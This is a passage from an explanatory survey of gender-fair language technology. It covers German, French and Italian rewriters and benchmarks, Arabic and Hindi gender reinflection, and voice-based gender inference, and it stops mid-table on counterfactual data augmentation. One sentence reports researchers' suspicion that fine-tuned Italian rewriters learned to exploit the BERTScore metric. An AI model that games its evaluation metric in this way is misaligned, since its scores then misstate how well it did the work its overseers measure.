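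The team used five prompts to ask three open models for gender-fair language where appropriate. EuroLLM 9B mostly kept to masculine or feminine forms, even when the gender was unknown. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B overused gender-fair forms. In the Wikipedia passages where the context made the gender clear, Gemma used a masculine or feminine form only 22% to 39% of the time, and Qwen 9% to 25%. Longer prompts with examples or step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem.

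Gemma and Qwen used gender-fair forms even more often when a passage was about queer people. This can do harm, for example when a model calls a group of transgender women in a clinic "Patient\*innen" instead of the feminine "Patientinnen", which would recognize them as women.

To study the second problem, Di Natale and colleagues had two DeepSeek models translate 272 sentences from Italian legal and administrative texts into German, with instructions to include non-binary people. Each sentence contained one word for a person or group in a gender-fair form. DeepSeek-V3 translated that word as instructed 50.7% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did so 74.6% of the time. It was better at finding natural neutral phrases, such as "die revisionsführende Person" (the person conducting the audit) for an Italian phrase that named a male and a female auditor.

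Reasoning did not help with the rest of the sentence. In roughly 15% of the sentences where either model got the main word right, another word still indicated a gender. R1, for example, wrote "Die Kandidat:in", with a feminine article, instead of "Der:die Kandidat:in". Both models also left masculine nouns inside compounds, such as "Bürger" in "Bürgerservice" (citizens' service). The 2023 network did this too, changing "Kundendaten" (customer data) to "Kund\*innendaten" in one paragraph but leaving "Kundenkarte" (customer card) unchanged in another.

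All these models are more than a year old, and the strongest current ones may well make fewer mistakes, but that is difficult to check automatically. Di Natale and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 classify the German translations, and each disagreed with the human annotator on 12% of them. The annotator considered 24 sentences incoherent, mostly because they mixed forms, as in "Die Kandidat:in". GPT-4.1 misjudged 91% of these and GPT-5.1 misjudged 78%.

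When one model grades another's German, it can miss faulty grammar. *Tackling the Generic Masculine* (Schmidt and Hess, 2026) presents a framework for testing whether an instruction makes a chatbot's German more gender-neutral. The chatbot answers 150 standard prompts, and a second model classifies each answer as masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed. The main score gives credit for both neutral words and inclusive forms, so it can show whether masculine generics become rarer. But none of the four categories is for faulty grammar, so an answer with "Die Kandidat:in" could easily count as a success.

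## French and Italian: avoiding masculine nouns in answers and in prompts

French and Italian writers who want to avoid a masculine noun often replace it with a different word, which can change the grammar of the whole sentence and sometimes its meaning. In German, a rewriter can often keep the noun and change its ending.

### Four ways to avoid a masculine noun

Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, give the example "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati" (all the senators have been informed). Every word except "sono" is masculine. The table shows their neutral version, which rephrases the sentence, and three other versions that a rewriter could produce:

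| Option | Italian sentence | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Name both genders | Tutte le senatrici e tutti i senatori sono stati informati | All the female senators and all the male senators have been informed |
| Collective noun | Tutto il Senato è stato informato | The whole Senate has been informed |
| Rephrase | Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione | Every member of the Senate has received the information |
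| New ending | Tuttə lə senatorə sono statə informatə | All the senators have been informed |

Naming both genders leaves part of the sentence masculine. In Italian and French, a participle or adjective that refers to women and men together takes the masculine plural, so "stati informati" (been informed) doesn't change. Naming both also leaves out people who are neither women nor men. French writers can merge the two forms with a raised dot, as in "un·e professeur·e" (a teacher), but then the articles and adjectives need dots too, much as they need asterisks in German.

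A collective noun has a fixed grammatical gender, whoever belongs to the group. It is usually singular, so the verb and participle must also become singular. The meaning can also shift from the people to the institution. For example, a letter to its president may be enough to inform the Senate without informing all the senators.

Rephrasing can avoid gender agreement. "Ha ricevuto" (has received) doesn't have to match the gender of its subject, whereas "stati informati" (been informed) does. But rephrasing can also introduce new agreement. Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) give an example in *GFG* from a university document, where "gli iscritti" (those enrolled) becomes "le persone iscritte" (the enrolled people). The article and participle become feminine because "persone" is a feminine noun, even when it refers to men. The main risk to the meaning is vagueness, since a phrase like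 "people who work" covers far more people than the noun it replaces.

The new ending in the last row is the schwa, a letter for the vowel at the start of the English word "about". Using it keeps the sentence structure and meaning, but the rewriter has to add it to every word that shows a person's gender and to no others. *Making An Italian Non Binary Language* (Grossi, 2026) traces the new Italian forms to LGBTQIA+ spaces and compares them with the ending "-e" in Spanish and Portuguese. According to Piergentili and colleagues, such forms appear mostly on social media and in online LGBTQIA+ communities, and more formal settings generally don't accept them.

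### GeNRe: collective nouns in French

In *GeNRe*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) built a French rewriter that replaces masculine plural nouns with collective ones. They chose collective nouns because they need no new spellings or punctuation, which many French speakers dislike. But they acknowledge that neutral wording seemed less effective against the male bias of masculine generics in studies of French readers. Those studies did not test collective nouns specifically.

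The rewriter uses a dictionary of 315 pairs, such as "lecteurs" (readers) and "lectorat" (readership). Doyen and Todirascu took 105 entries from a linguist's list and collected 46 from the media and the internet. The other 164, more than half the dictionary, are words for speakers of a language, such as "anglophonie" for "anglophones", so they are of little use for ordinary text about doctors, customers or teachers.

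In the sentence "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" (avid readers fund the newspaper), the program finds "lecteurs" in its dictionary and replaces it with "lectorat". A parser with some extra rules then identifies the words that must agree with the noun, and another program changes their forms. The article "les" becomes "le", the adjective "assidus" becomes "assidu", and the verb "financent" becomes "finance". If the program finds no noun from its dictionary, it returns the sentence unchanged.

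Both grammatical steps often fail. On the test sentences, the program found 83% of the words that needed to change, and about 77% of the words it picked out did need to change. When it picked out the right word, it produced the correct form only 75% of the time.

Doyen and Todirascu also used the program's output to train two fairly small language models, T5 and M2M100, and tried three prompts with Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024. One prompt simply asked for collective nouns, one specified which noun to use, and one asked Claude to correct the grammar of the program's output. The table gives the word error rate (WER) on 250 sentences from Wikipedia and 250 from the European Parliament:

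| Version | Wikipedia | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 12.61% | 12.45% |
| Rules | 4.03% | 3.81% |
| T5 | 6.73% | 4.26% |
| M2M100 | 6.57% | 4.25% |
| Claude, choosing the noun itself | 13.87% | 10.71% |
| Claude, given the noun | 4.70% | 4.20% |
| Claude, correcting the rules' output | 11.28% | 8.99% |

GeNRe's rules removed 68% of the initial WER on Wikipedia and 69% on the parliamentary text, less than the English rewriters removed but well above the German network's 36%. The comparison favors GeNRe, however, because its test sentences came from a collection that Doyen and Todirascu built by searching for nouns in its dictionary. The scores don't measure how many masculine nouns it would miss in ordinary text.

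Claude did almost as well as the rules when it received the right noun. Without the noun, Claude's output on Wikipedia text was further from the reference than the unedited text was. Some of those differences may have been acceptable rewrites, but others clearly were not. For example, a king's debt "aux marchands" (to the merchants) became a debt "au négoce" (to trade).

Asking Claude to correct the grammar also backfired. In one sentence, it wrote "les rebelles cachés" (the hidden rebels) where the reference had "la rébellion cachée" (the hidden rebellion). It apparently changed the collective noun back to a masculine one, much as some English grammar checkers change singular "they" back to "he".

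### Errors of grammar and of meaning

Doyen and Todirascu counted 169 grammatical errors in the rules' output, or about one for every three sentences. Most involved adjectives and verbs. In "la citoyenneté seront en contact direct avec la Commission" (the citizenry will be in direct contact with the Commission), the rules replaced a plural noun with a singular one but left the verb plural. T5 and M2M100 made slightly fewer grammatical errors (143 and 163), but they also made errors that the rules did not. T5 dropped a special character in "main-d'œuvre" (workforce), and M2M100 changed the Russian name "Zemski" to "Nebski".

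Even with better grammar, some rewrites would not make sense. "L'un des auteurs" (one of the authors) became "l'un de l'autorat" (one of the authorship), which makes no sense in French because a collective noun doesn't pick out individuals. Another sentence called some election candidates "représentants" (representatives) of the Kurdish community, and the rules made them part of its "représentation". Even with the collective noun in its prompt, Claude kept "représentants", which makes sense but is masculine.

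Even the human references sometimes shift the meaning. A speaker in the European Parliament asked someone to inform "les députés européens chargés des dossiers agricoles", the members who deal with agriculture. The reference changes this to "le parlement européen chargé des dossiers agricoles", so the message goes to the whole Parliament. A rewriter that produced exactly this sentence would have a WER of zero despite the change in meaning.

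People also disagree about what counts as an error of meaning. Before discussing their decisions, the two annotators agreed on 55% of such errors in the Wikipedia sentences but only 27% in the parliamentary ones. Doyen and Todirascu point out that many collective nouns are rare in everyday French, which makes it hard to say whether a sentence is wrong or just unfamiliar.

### The Italian Gender-Fair Generation challenge

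In December 2024, Frenda and colleagues presented a set of tests for language models in Italian. The models had to find gendered expressions, rewrite them, and translate English into gender-fair Italian. The rewriting test used sentences from University of Brescia administrative documents, the European Parliament, and a collection designed to test the schwa, a new gender-neutral ending. The models had to use existing neutral words for the first two sources and the schwa for the third.

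The five annotators of the university documents marked 3,772 masculine or feminine expressions that stood for mixed groups, but only 31 whose gender didn't match that of a known person, as in "il professore ordinario Maria Rossi" (the full professor Maria Rossi, with a masculine title). Neutralising that title would remove the mismatch, but the feminine "la professoressa" would also remove it and show that Rossi is a woman.

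*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports results for four open models. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, got the best rewriting scores. An automatic classifier labelled 61% of its rewrites of the university documents as neutral, and 54% of its rewrites of the parliamentary sentences. In a manual check of 50 outputs from each set, only 40% were fully neutral and 38% were still fully gendered. Some neutral rewrites lost information, such as by replacing "ricercatori" (researchers) with "persone che lavorano" (people who work).

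The model used the schwa more often, replacing the gendered endings in 64% of the outputs and keeping them in only 6%. But in 29% of outputs it put the schwa where it didn't belong, including in "lə opzione" (the option), which doesn't refer to a person, and "pazientə" (patient), although "paziente" already covers all genders. In 28% it used the schwa in the right place but with the wrong form. Models can apparently imitate a new ending easily but have trouble using it correctly, probably because they have seen few examples.

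### Neutrality and preserved meaning

The classifier in the Italian challenge checks whether a sentence is neutral, but not whether it still has the same meaning. Piergentili and colleagues measured both in 2025. They had models rewrite 750 Italian sentences from the European Parliament that contained unnecessary gendered words. GPT-4o judged whether each output was neutral. They measured meaning with BERTScore, which compares the numerical representations of the words in two texts and gives a higher score the more similar those representations are.

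They used BERTScore rather than WER because a good neutral version may need a different sentence structure. Professional rewrites of the same sentences averaged 93.3 out of 100. The team subtracted one standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary, to get a minimum for human-level quality:

93.34 − 5.46 = 87.88

The table shows results for some of the models. All except Inclusively received eight examples and one of four prompts, and the ranges cover the four prompts.

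| Model | Neutral outputs | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74–89% | 93.2–95.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51–57% | 88.1–90.3 |
| Phi 4 14B | 47–50% | 90.9–91.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 20–26% | 96.2–97.6 |
| Minerva 7B, trained for Italian | 21–23% | 87.8–89.0 |
| Inclusively, a dedicated Italian rewriter | 39% | 96.4 |

A very high BERTScore is a bad sign here, because an unedited sentence would score 100 for meaning and still be gendered. Qwen3 4B comes close to that because it changed little. Inclusively, the rewriter from *Towards AI-Assisted Inclusive Language Writing in Italian Formal Communications* (Greco, La Quatra et al., 2025), also scored above the professionals on similarity but left most sentences gendered. Only GPT-4.1 did well on both similarity and gender neutrality. Its best result came from a short English instruction, while more detailed prompts that listed possible strategies gave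 74% to 75%.

Piergentili and colleagues then trained six of the smaller models on artificial pairs of gendered and neutral sentences. The full set had 162,778 pairs, but the two sentences in some pairs differed in more than gender, so the team made a second set from the half with the highest BERTScore.

After training on the full set, four of the six models made more sentences neutral than Llama 3.3 70B had, despite being at most a fifth of its size. But they also added unrelated content, and their similarity scores fell. After training on the filtered set, the models kept the meaning but became only slightly better at neutralising, and two became worse. The filter probably removed many good examples along with the bad ones. A pair like "all the senators have been informed" and "every member of the Senate has received the information" has to differ in many words, so a filter that favours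 similar sentences tends to keep the easiest rewrites.

The team also suspects that the models trained on the filtered set learned to exploit BERTScore. A second similarity measure ranked their outputs differently, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.91 for the full set. This is weak evidence because the filtered models' scores were close together, so small differences can change the ranking. Neither measure can replace a reader who checks that the meaning is preserved, for example that the senators are still the ones who were informed.

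### Asking for a neutral translation

A translator that produces neutral text from the start would need no rewriter. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues, February 2024) tested whether translators do this with English sentences that did not specify people's gender. Without special instructions, Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 produced neutral Italian about 3% of the time, mostly by chance.

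The team then gave GPT-4 three worked examples. One translated "of the writers" first as the masculine "degli scrittori" and then as the neutral "di chi scrive" (of those who write). With such examples, 65% to 70% of the translations were fully neutral and about 15% partly neutral. The results differed little whether or not the examples contained nouns from the test, so GPT-4 was not just copying the solutions.

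Three of the researchers judged the translations, and they agreed almost perfectly on whether a translation was neutral but only moderately on whether it was acceptable. "L'autorità giudiziaria" (the judicial authority) passed as a translation of "the judges". "Rapporteur" became "chi ha redatto la relazione" (the person who wrote the report), although a rapporteur presents a report and may not have written it. One rater also rejected "people working in journalism" for "journalists", because a newspaper's accountant works in journalism too. Overall, 20% to 30% of the neutral wordings were borderline.

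Later work suggests that producing neutral or inclusive wording is harder for models than recognising when to use it. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Negri and colleagues, 2025) tested translation from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. The models could recognise when a neutral translation was appropriate but did not consistently produce one. *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) found that models rarely used inclusive forms in French for the 806 sentences that called for them. Prompts with moral arguments or linguistic guidance helped, and prompts with both worked best, but the results were still poor.

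### Masculine nouns in the prompt

A French chatbot asked about "les clients" may answer with many masculine nouns partly because the question contained one. If so, rewriting the question could reduce bias without editing the answer. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2026) seems at first to show a large effect. Across six models, 79% of responses contained masculine generics when the prompt did, compared with 28% when it didn't.

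But the two sets of prompts contained different questions, not two wordings of the same ones. The 10,000 prompts without masculine generics included "Can goldfish survive in mint syrup?" and a request for a perfume advertisement. The 4,556 prompts with them included "What are the requirements to become a lifeguard?", which used the masculine "sauveteur" for lifeguard. An answer about becoming a lifeguard can hardly avoid mentioning people, but the goldfish question can be answered without mentioning any.

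The other figures show how much this matters. The ranges cover the six models:

| Measure | Prompts without masculine generics | Prompts with masculine generics |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with masculine generics | 27–30% | 72–85% |
| The same, counting only responses with nouns for people | 69–76% | 92–96% |
| Masculine generics as a share of nouns for people | 54–59% | 77–80% |
| Neutral nouns as a share of nouns for people | 15–18% | 5–9% |
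| Responses with inclusive forms | 0.09–0.92% | 0.38–2.09% |

Among responses that contain nouns for people, the averages are about 73% and 95%, so the gap shrinks from 51 percentage points to 22. The averages imply that about 38% of responses to the first set contained such nouns, compared with 83% for the second. Much of the original gap therefore comes from the subject of the questions.

Even the remaining 22 points may not come from wording. A model that explains how to become a "sauveteur" will repeat the word, and questions about occupations call for more nouns for people than questions about medicines do. Doyen and Todirascu conclude that masculine generics in prompts lead to more masculine generics in responses. This is plausible, but their comparison can't show how much a rewrite would help.

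The study is more informative about what models do when they aren't asked to use inclusive language. Fewer than 1% of the responses to the first set of prompts contained an inclusive form. Llama 3 8B used the most, usually with the feminine ending in brackets, as in "vendeur(euse)" (salesperson), but it sometimes formed them incorrectly or used them for things rather than people. No model used new pronouns such as "iel", roughly the French equivalent of singular "they", except to explain them. Neutral words, mainly "personne" (person), were more common and appeared in 9% to 13% of responses.

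People who answered similar questions also tended to use masculine generics. In two collections of human writing, these appeared in 74% and 73% of the responses that contained nouns for people. The models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old, so newer ones may differ.

### Editing the question or the answer

To test a prompt rewrite, researchers would have to ask the same question in two wordings and compare the answers. For example, they could ask once about becoming a "sauveteur" (rescuer, masculine) and once about working "dans le sauvetage" (in rescue). The closest evidence is the German experiment in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, in which inclusive wording reduced but did not remove the model's preference for masculine words.

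The French results suggest a similar limit, since nearly three quarters of the responses with nouns for people contained a masculine generic even when the prompt did not. Removing the masculine noun from the prompt is clearly not enough to keep masculine generics out of the answers, though an inclusive noun might work better than no noun at all.

An explicit request seems more effective than a local rewrite of the prompt. The examples and instructions given to GPT-4 raised the share of fully neutral translations from about 3% to at least 65%. Schmidt and Hess found that a strict instruction to be gender-neutral substantially increased neutral and mixed forms in a chatbot's German answers. Users can add such a request without changing their original question.

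A program that rewrites the answer can work from the masculine nouns the model actually used, but the reader sees all its mistakes, including "la citoyenneté seront". Grammatical errors probably do less harm in a rewritten prompt, since models can usually interpret faulty sentences, but a change of meaning may do more harm there because the model then answers a different question. For example, GeNRe's collective noun turns "Combien gagnent les soldats ?" (how much do soldiers earn?), a question about salaries, into "Combien gagne l'armée ?" (how much does the army earn?).

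## Arabic and Hindi: changing verbs and adjectives to match the speaker

In Hindi, a man says "main gaya" for "I went" and a woman says "main gayi". English has one form for both, and according to Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026), speech translators may use the masculine verb for a woman. The rewriter has to make the translation match a particular person rather than make it neutral, so it needs information about that person's gender and has to change every word that shows it.

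Arabic shows the speaker's gender in other places. First-person verbs are the same for everyone ("katabtu", I wrote), but many nouns, adjectives and participles are not. In "I am going to my office", a man uses "dhahib" for "going" and a woman uses "dhahiba". The listener's gender matters too, as in an example from Alhafni, Habash and colleagues (2022), in *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting*:

| Speaker | Listeners | Arabic for "Really glad to know you, gentlemen/ladies" |
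|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Sa'id haqqan bi-ma'rifatikum ya sada |
| Woman | Men | Sa'ida haqqan bi-ma'rifatikum ya sada |
| Man | Women | Sa'id haqqan bi-ma'rifatikunna ya sayyidat |
| Woman | Women | Sa'ida haqqan bi-ma'rifatikunna ya sayyidat |

"Sa'id" (glad) changes with the speaker. The ending "-kum" (you) and the noun "sada" (gentlemen) change with the listeners.

### The first Arabic rewriters

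Many feminine words in Arabic end in "-a", but a program can't change a word's gender simply by adding or removing that ending. Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2020), in *Gender-Aware Reinflection using Linguistically Enhanced Neural Models*, give several reasons. "Khalifa" (caliph) has the ending but is masculine, and adding it to "rajul" (man) produces a word that doesn't exist. "Muhimma" can be the feminine form of "important" or a noun meaning "mission", which has no masculine counterpart. Other words change in the middle or completely, such as "ahmar" and "hamra'" (red) or "akh" and "ukht" (brother and sister).

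Habash, Bouamor and Chung (2019), in *Automatic Gender Identification and Reinflection in Arabic*, built the first collection of Arabic sentences for this task. They took 11,240 subtitle sentences whose English version contained a word such as "I" or "my". Where the Arabic showed the speaker's gender, native speakers wrote an opposite-gender version. About 91% of the sentences didn't show it, and of the rest, 636 were masculine and 362 feminine. The team added the rewritten versions to the inputs to make the numbers equal.

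Their rewriter first classified a sentence as masculine, feminine or unmarked. If the gender didn't match the speaker, a neural network rewrote the sentence letter by letter. On the development set, 91.75% of sentences were already correct without any changes. The rewriter got 95.42% right when the speaker was a man and 94.68% when the speaker was a woman, about 40% fewer errors than with no rewriting.

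Some of the remaining errors were gendered words that the network failed to change, and others were unnecessary changes. The network turned the Arabic for "for tickling" into a nonsense word, probably because the last letter resembles the feminine ending. In a few cases it repeated text at length or cut the sentence short.

In 2020, Alhafni and colleagues replaced the separate masculine and feminine networks with a single network that takes the desired gender as an input. They also gave it each word's possible genders, as listed by another program. The score rose by 3.6 points, but 68% of the errors were gendered words that the network hadn't changed.

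### Identify, re-inflect and choose

The same three researchers then split the job into smaller steps. Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022), in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*, used a larger collection of 80,326 sentences that covers "you" as well as "I". Their rewriter works as follows:

1. A language model labels each word according to whether it shows the speaker's gender, the listener's gender or neither. It labels the main part of the word and any attached pronoun separately, because a word like "your princess" can show two people's genders.
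2. For each word that doesn't match, the program looks for the other form in the training data. If it finds none, it tries a program that generates Arabic word forms, and after that a small neural network that spells out the new word.
3. If these steps produce several candidates, a language model scores the complete sentences and keeps the most probable one.

The team scored the rewriter with F0.5, which combines precision (P) and recall (R), both calculated here for individual edits rather than whole sentences:

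F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The F0.5 score gives more weight to precision than to recall, which suits a rewriter because unnecessary edits do more harm than missed ones. The best version had a precision of 88.86% and a recall of 86.69%, for an F0.5 of 88.42. On the development set, the new rewriter scored 88.30, while an adapted version of the 2020 network scored 65.27.

On that set, 5.5% of the rewritten sentences contained an error. Two thirds of these errors came from the first step, even though it labelled 98.9% of words correctly. Most words don't show anyone's gender, which makes high overall accuracy easier to reach.

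There were also more errors in sentences addressed to women (928) than in sentences addressed to men (547), although the data was balanced. The speaker's gender made almost no difference, with 748 errors for male speakers and 727 for female speakers.

### Correcting Google's Arabic

Alhafni and colleagues also tried the rewriter on Arabic from Google Translate. They compared the English-to-Arabic output with a reference for each combination of speaker and listener, using BLEU, the score for overlapping wording:

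| Speaker and listener | Google Translate | After the rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Man to man | 13.59 | 13.71 |
| Woman to man | 13.15 | 13.64 |
| Man to woman | 11.38 | 13.30 |
| Woman to woman | 10.96 | 13.23 |

All the scores are low, partly because a translation can differ from the single reference in many ways unrelated to gender. The difference between the rows is more informative. Google's output scored 2.63 points higher against the reference for two men than against the one for two women, and the rewriter reduced that gap to 0.48.

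The gap fits what Habash and colleagues found in April 2019. In Google's Arabic translations, sentences that showed the speaker's gender were masculine about ten times as often as feminine. In the original subtitles the ratio was less than two to one, so the translator exaggerated an existing imbalance.

### Later Arabic results

In 2022, five teams competed to build a better rewriter, using a new test set. None beat the existing rewriter, which scored 87.78, while the winning team scored 75.42. But punctuation strongly affected the ranking. When Alhafni and colleagues removed it and rescored the outputs, a team called CasaNLP rose from 55.45 to 87.04, almost level with the existing rewriter's 87.65, so most of the errors counted against that team had nothing to do with gender.

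The new test also shows how often Arabic sentences need this kind of edit. All 5,000 of its original subtitle sentences had a first- or second-person pronoun in English. About 38% of the Arabic versions showed the listener's gender, and fewer than 7% showed the speaker's. A woman using an Arabic translator may therefore see more errors in what other people say to her than in what she says about herself.

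These systems all date from 2022 or earlier. A current language model would probably be better at working out which words refer to whom, but it could also change wording unrelated to gender, as GPT-3.5 did in English.

### HGAST: a correction layer for Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati

In September 2026, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Indore announced HGAST, short for Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation. It corrects the output of existing systems that translate spoken English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati, without retraining them. According to Free Press Journal, HGAST determines the speaker's gender from the voice and uses the sentence to find the right verb form. A language model then substitutes that form under restrictions, and a last step checks that the meaning and grammar are otherwise unchanged.

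The program has to examine the sentence because a Hindi verb doesn't always agree with its subject. "Main gaya" (I went) must become "main gayi" when the speaker is a woman. But a man says "maine chitthi likhi" (I wrote a letter) with the feminine verb "likhi", because the verb agrees with "chitthi" (letter), a feminine noun. A program that made all his verbs masculine would introduce a grammatical error.

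Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) gives an accuracy for female speakers of up to 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. There doesn't seem to be a published paper on HGAST yet. The figures are hard to interpret alone. "Up to" suggests these are the best of several results, and a program that used feminine forms for every speaker would also score 100% for women while getting every man wrong. Judging HGAST would require the accuracy before the correction and the accuracy for men, whom the original translators presumably handled well. If HGAST misclassified a man's voice, it could make a correct verb wrong.

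### When the Hindi verb agrees with the object

The construction in "maine chitthi likhi" can also remove a person's gender from a translation. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (Savi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "She completed the project", which becomes "usne project pura kiya". In this kind of past-tense sentence, the subject takes the ending "-ne" and the verb agrees with the object, so "kiya" is masculine because "project" is. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation* (2021) notes that Hindi third-person pronouns don't show gender either. The respectful plural that Hindi speakers use for one person can also hide gender.

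The Hindi sentence "Maine project pura kiya" (I completed the project) is correct for a speaker of any gender, so a rewriter has nothing to fix. But when the same construction is used to translate an English sentence about "she", a Hindi reader can't tell that the English mentioned a woman.

Savi and colleagues tested how often this happens, using 15,750 artificial English sentences that indicate a person's gender. An automatic classifier could recover the gender from only 11% of the translations by GPT-4o-mini and 16% of those by Sarvam, an Indian translation system. Explicitly telling Sarvam to preserve gender did not help; the figure fell to 15%.

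The team then tried two remedies. Both have GPT-4o-mini write five candidate translations and pick one, so neither is strictly a local rewrite, and other wording can change too. The first remedy looks for a candidate that avoids the problem. It gives each candidate a score:

S = 0.35 × Q + G − 0.35 × E

Q roughly estimates translation quality, G rewards a recoverable gender, and E penalizes constructions that hide it. For "She started working as a social worker in 2020", this method replaced a sentence containing "usne" with one ending in "karyarat hui" (became employed), where "hui" is feminine.

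The second remedy keeps the construction and adds the word "mahila" (woman) or "purush" (man). It also varies the prompt depending on where the English sentence gives the gender. With this remedy, the classifier found a recoverable gender in 54% of GPT-4o-mini's translations, compared with 30% for the first.

Two people fluent in Hindi also compared the original translations with the new ones for 150 sentences. The first method preserved gender in 8.3 percentage points more of the translations, with almost no loss of fluency. The table gives their judgments of the second method, with fluency on a scale from 1 to 5:

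| English example | Gender preserved, before | Gender preserved, after | Fluency, before | Fluency, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She started working as a social worker in 2020. | 15% | 80% | 4.15 | 4.06 |
| The engineer completed the project. Later, she received an award. | 6% | 77% | 4.57 | 2.67 |
| The engineer met with the nurse because he needed advice. | 10% | 87% | 4.35 | 3.37 |
| All three types | 10.3% | 81.3% | 4.36 | 3.37 |

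Adding a word does little harm when the English gives the gender directly, and the most harm when the pronoun comes in a second sentence. In one translation, a clerk who "received an award" became "vah purush ne" (roughly "that man"), which is unnatural Hindi for "he". The method can also add an unnecessary word, as in "ek mahila engineer bani" (became a woman engineer), where the verb "bani" is already feminine. Overall, the raters preferred the original translation in 42% of judgments and the new one in 39%, with the rest tied.

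The classifier and the second method both look for words like "mahila", so the automatic score could have overstated the method's performance. But human raters found a recoverable gender 81% of the time, compared with 54% for the classifier. The gain in preserved gender therefore seems real for these artificial sentences, though the result may differ for ordinary text.

It is less clear how often readers would want the extra word. "Usne project pura kiya" counts as a failure here but would be a success for a rewriter that aims at neutral text. In a longer passage, a nearby sentence may already show that the person is a woman. Calling someone a "woman engineer" where the English only said "she" can draw attention to her gender, and perhaps suggest that a woman in that job is unusual. Adding the word is most justified when gender affects the meaning, as when readers rely on "he" to know whether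 the engineer or the nurse needed advice.

### Guessing gender from a voice

HGAST relies on the speaker's voice, and some speech translators use the same information without a separate rewriter. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues explain in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* that a system translating directly from audio can use vocal characteristics, which a written transcript loses. Such systems can still be biased. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) compared three models and found that the one with the lowest overall translation quality conveyed the speaker's gender most accurately. When a model's internal representation of the audio contained little information about gender, its translations tended to use masculine forms.

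Training can make a speech translation model use the speaker's voice more. In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, Bansal, Joshi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) had a language model correct the translations in their training data to match each speaker's gender, then trained the speech translator on the corrected text. The translator's results for female speakers on a standard test improved by 70 percentage points.

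The objection is that a voice doesn't determine a person's gender. Conti, Fucci and colleagues warn in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* that both masculine defaults and assumptions based on the voice can misgender speakers. Gaido, Fucci and colleagues also call vocal traits "possibly-misleading" in *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models*. A translator that always writes "gaya" is wrong for every woman. One that relies on pitch is right for most women, but it may still write "gaya" for a transgender woman with a low voice and may now write "gayi" for a man with a high one.

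An evaluation can build in the same assumption. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) prompts a model that grades translations to determine the speaker's gender from the audio and give a low score if the translation is wrong or ambiguous. A translation could therefore lose marks for using "gayi", the form the transgender woman chose, or for being gender-neutral.

The alternative is to let people state their gender. *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (2022) describes a website where users enter an Arabic or English sentence and choose the gender of the speaker, the listener or both. The site then shows the matching Arabic versions and highlights the gendered words. Bansal and colleagues also propose a model with one mode for when the gender is given in advance and another for when the system should not infer it. If nobody has stated a gender, Alhafni and colleagues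 (2020) recommend showing every version with a label, much as Google Translate does for some sentences.

Asking users their gender is the better default when they use a translator on their own phones, because they can answer once and change the setting later. Asking is harder for a recorded meeting with ten speakers, where somebody would have to enter each person's gender and, in Arabic, the gender of whoever is being addressed. If the translator guesses from voices instead, users should at least be able to correct the guesses.

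Stating a gender also helps only if the system offers that option. The Arabic rewriters produce only masculine and feminine forms. In 2020 their developers knew of no published linguistic research on other forms for Arabic, although they mention grassroots efforts to create some. A Hindi speaker who wants neither form can say "maine project pura kiya" ("I completed the project") without revealing a gender, because the verb agrees with the object. "I went" has no object, so its verb agrees with the speaker.

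## Training models on text with gendered words swapped or removed

Experiments since 2018 have mostly found that swapping or removing gendered words in a model's training text changes the model's associations, which rewriting its output doesn't do. But models also learn gender from names and other words that the edits leave in place, and most of the evidence comes from older models.

### Ten sentences about nurses

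Suppose a training text has ten sentences about nurses, nine with "she" and one with "he". Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped:

| | "She" | "He" |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped copies | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

In the original text, "she" is nine times as common as "he" near the word "nurse". After the rewrite, "nurse" no longer helps a model predict the pronoun.

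Swapping pronouns but not names can leave a gender association in the text. Suppose four of the nine "she" sentences are about a nurse called Mary. The program then produces sentences like "Mary is a nurse and he works nights". The pronouns are balanced, but eight of the 20 sentences still link nursing to a woman's name, and the model can learn from the rest of its training text that Mary is usually "she".

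The program could avoid such sentences by leaving a pronoun unchanged when it refers to a named person. The four sentences about Mary would then appear twice with "she", giving 14 uses of "she" and six of "he", so 70% of the pronouns would still be feminine. If all nine sentences named the nurse, the feminine share would rise from 90% to 95%.

### Swapping words in English

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, tested the method on a small language model and on two coreference models, which work out which words refer to the same person. They gave the coreference models sentences like "The doctor ran because he was late" and compared the scores for linking "he" and "she" to the occupation. For the language model, they compared the probability of each occupation after "He is a" and "She is a". The bias measure is the average size of the difference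 across occupations:

bias = average of |score with "he" − score with "she"|

The table shows bias and ordinary performance. The performance measure is F1 score for coreference (higher is better) and perplexity for the language model (lower is better).

| Model and method | Bias before | Bias after | Performance before | Performance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
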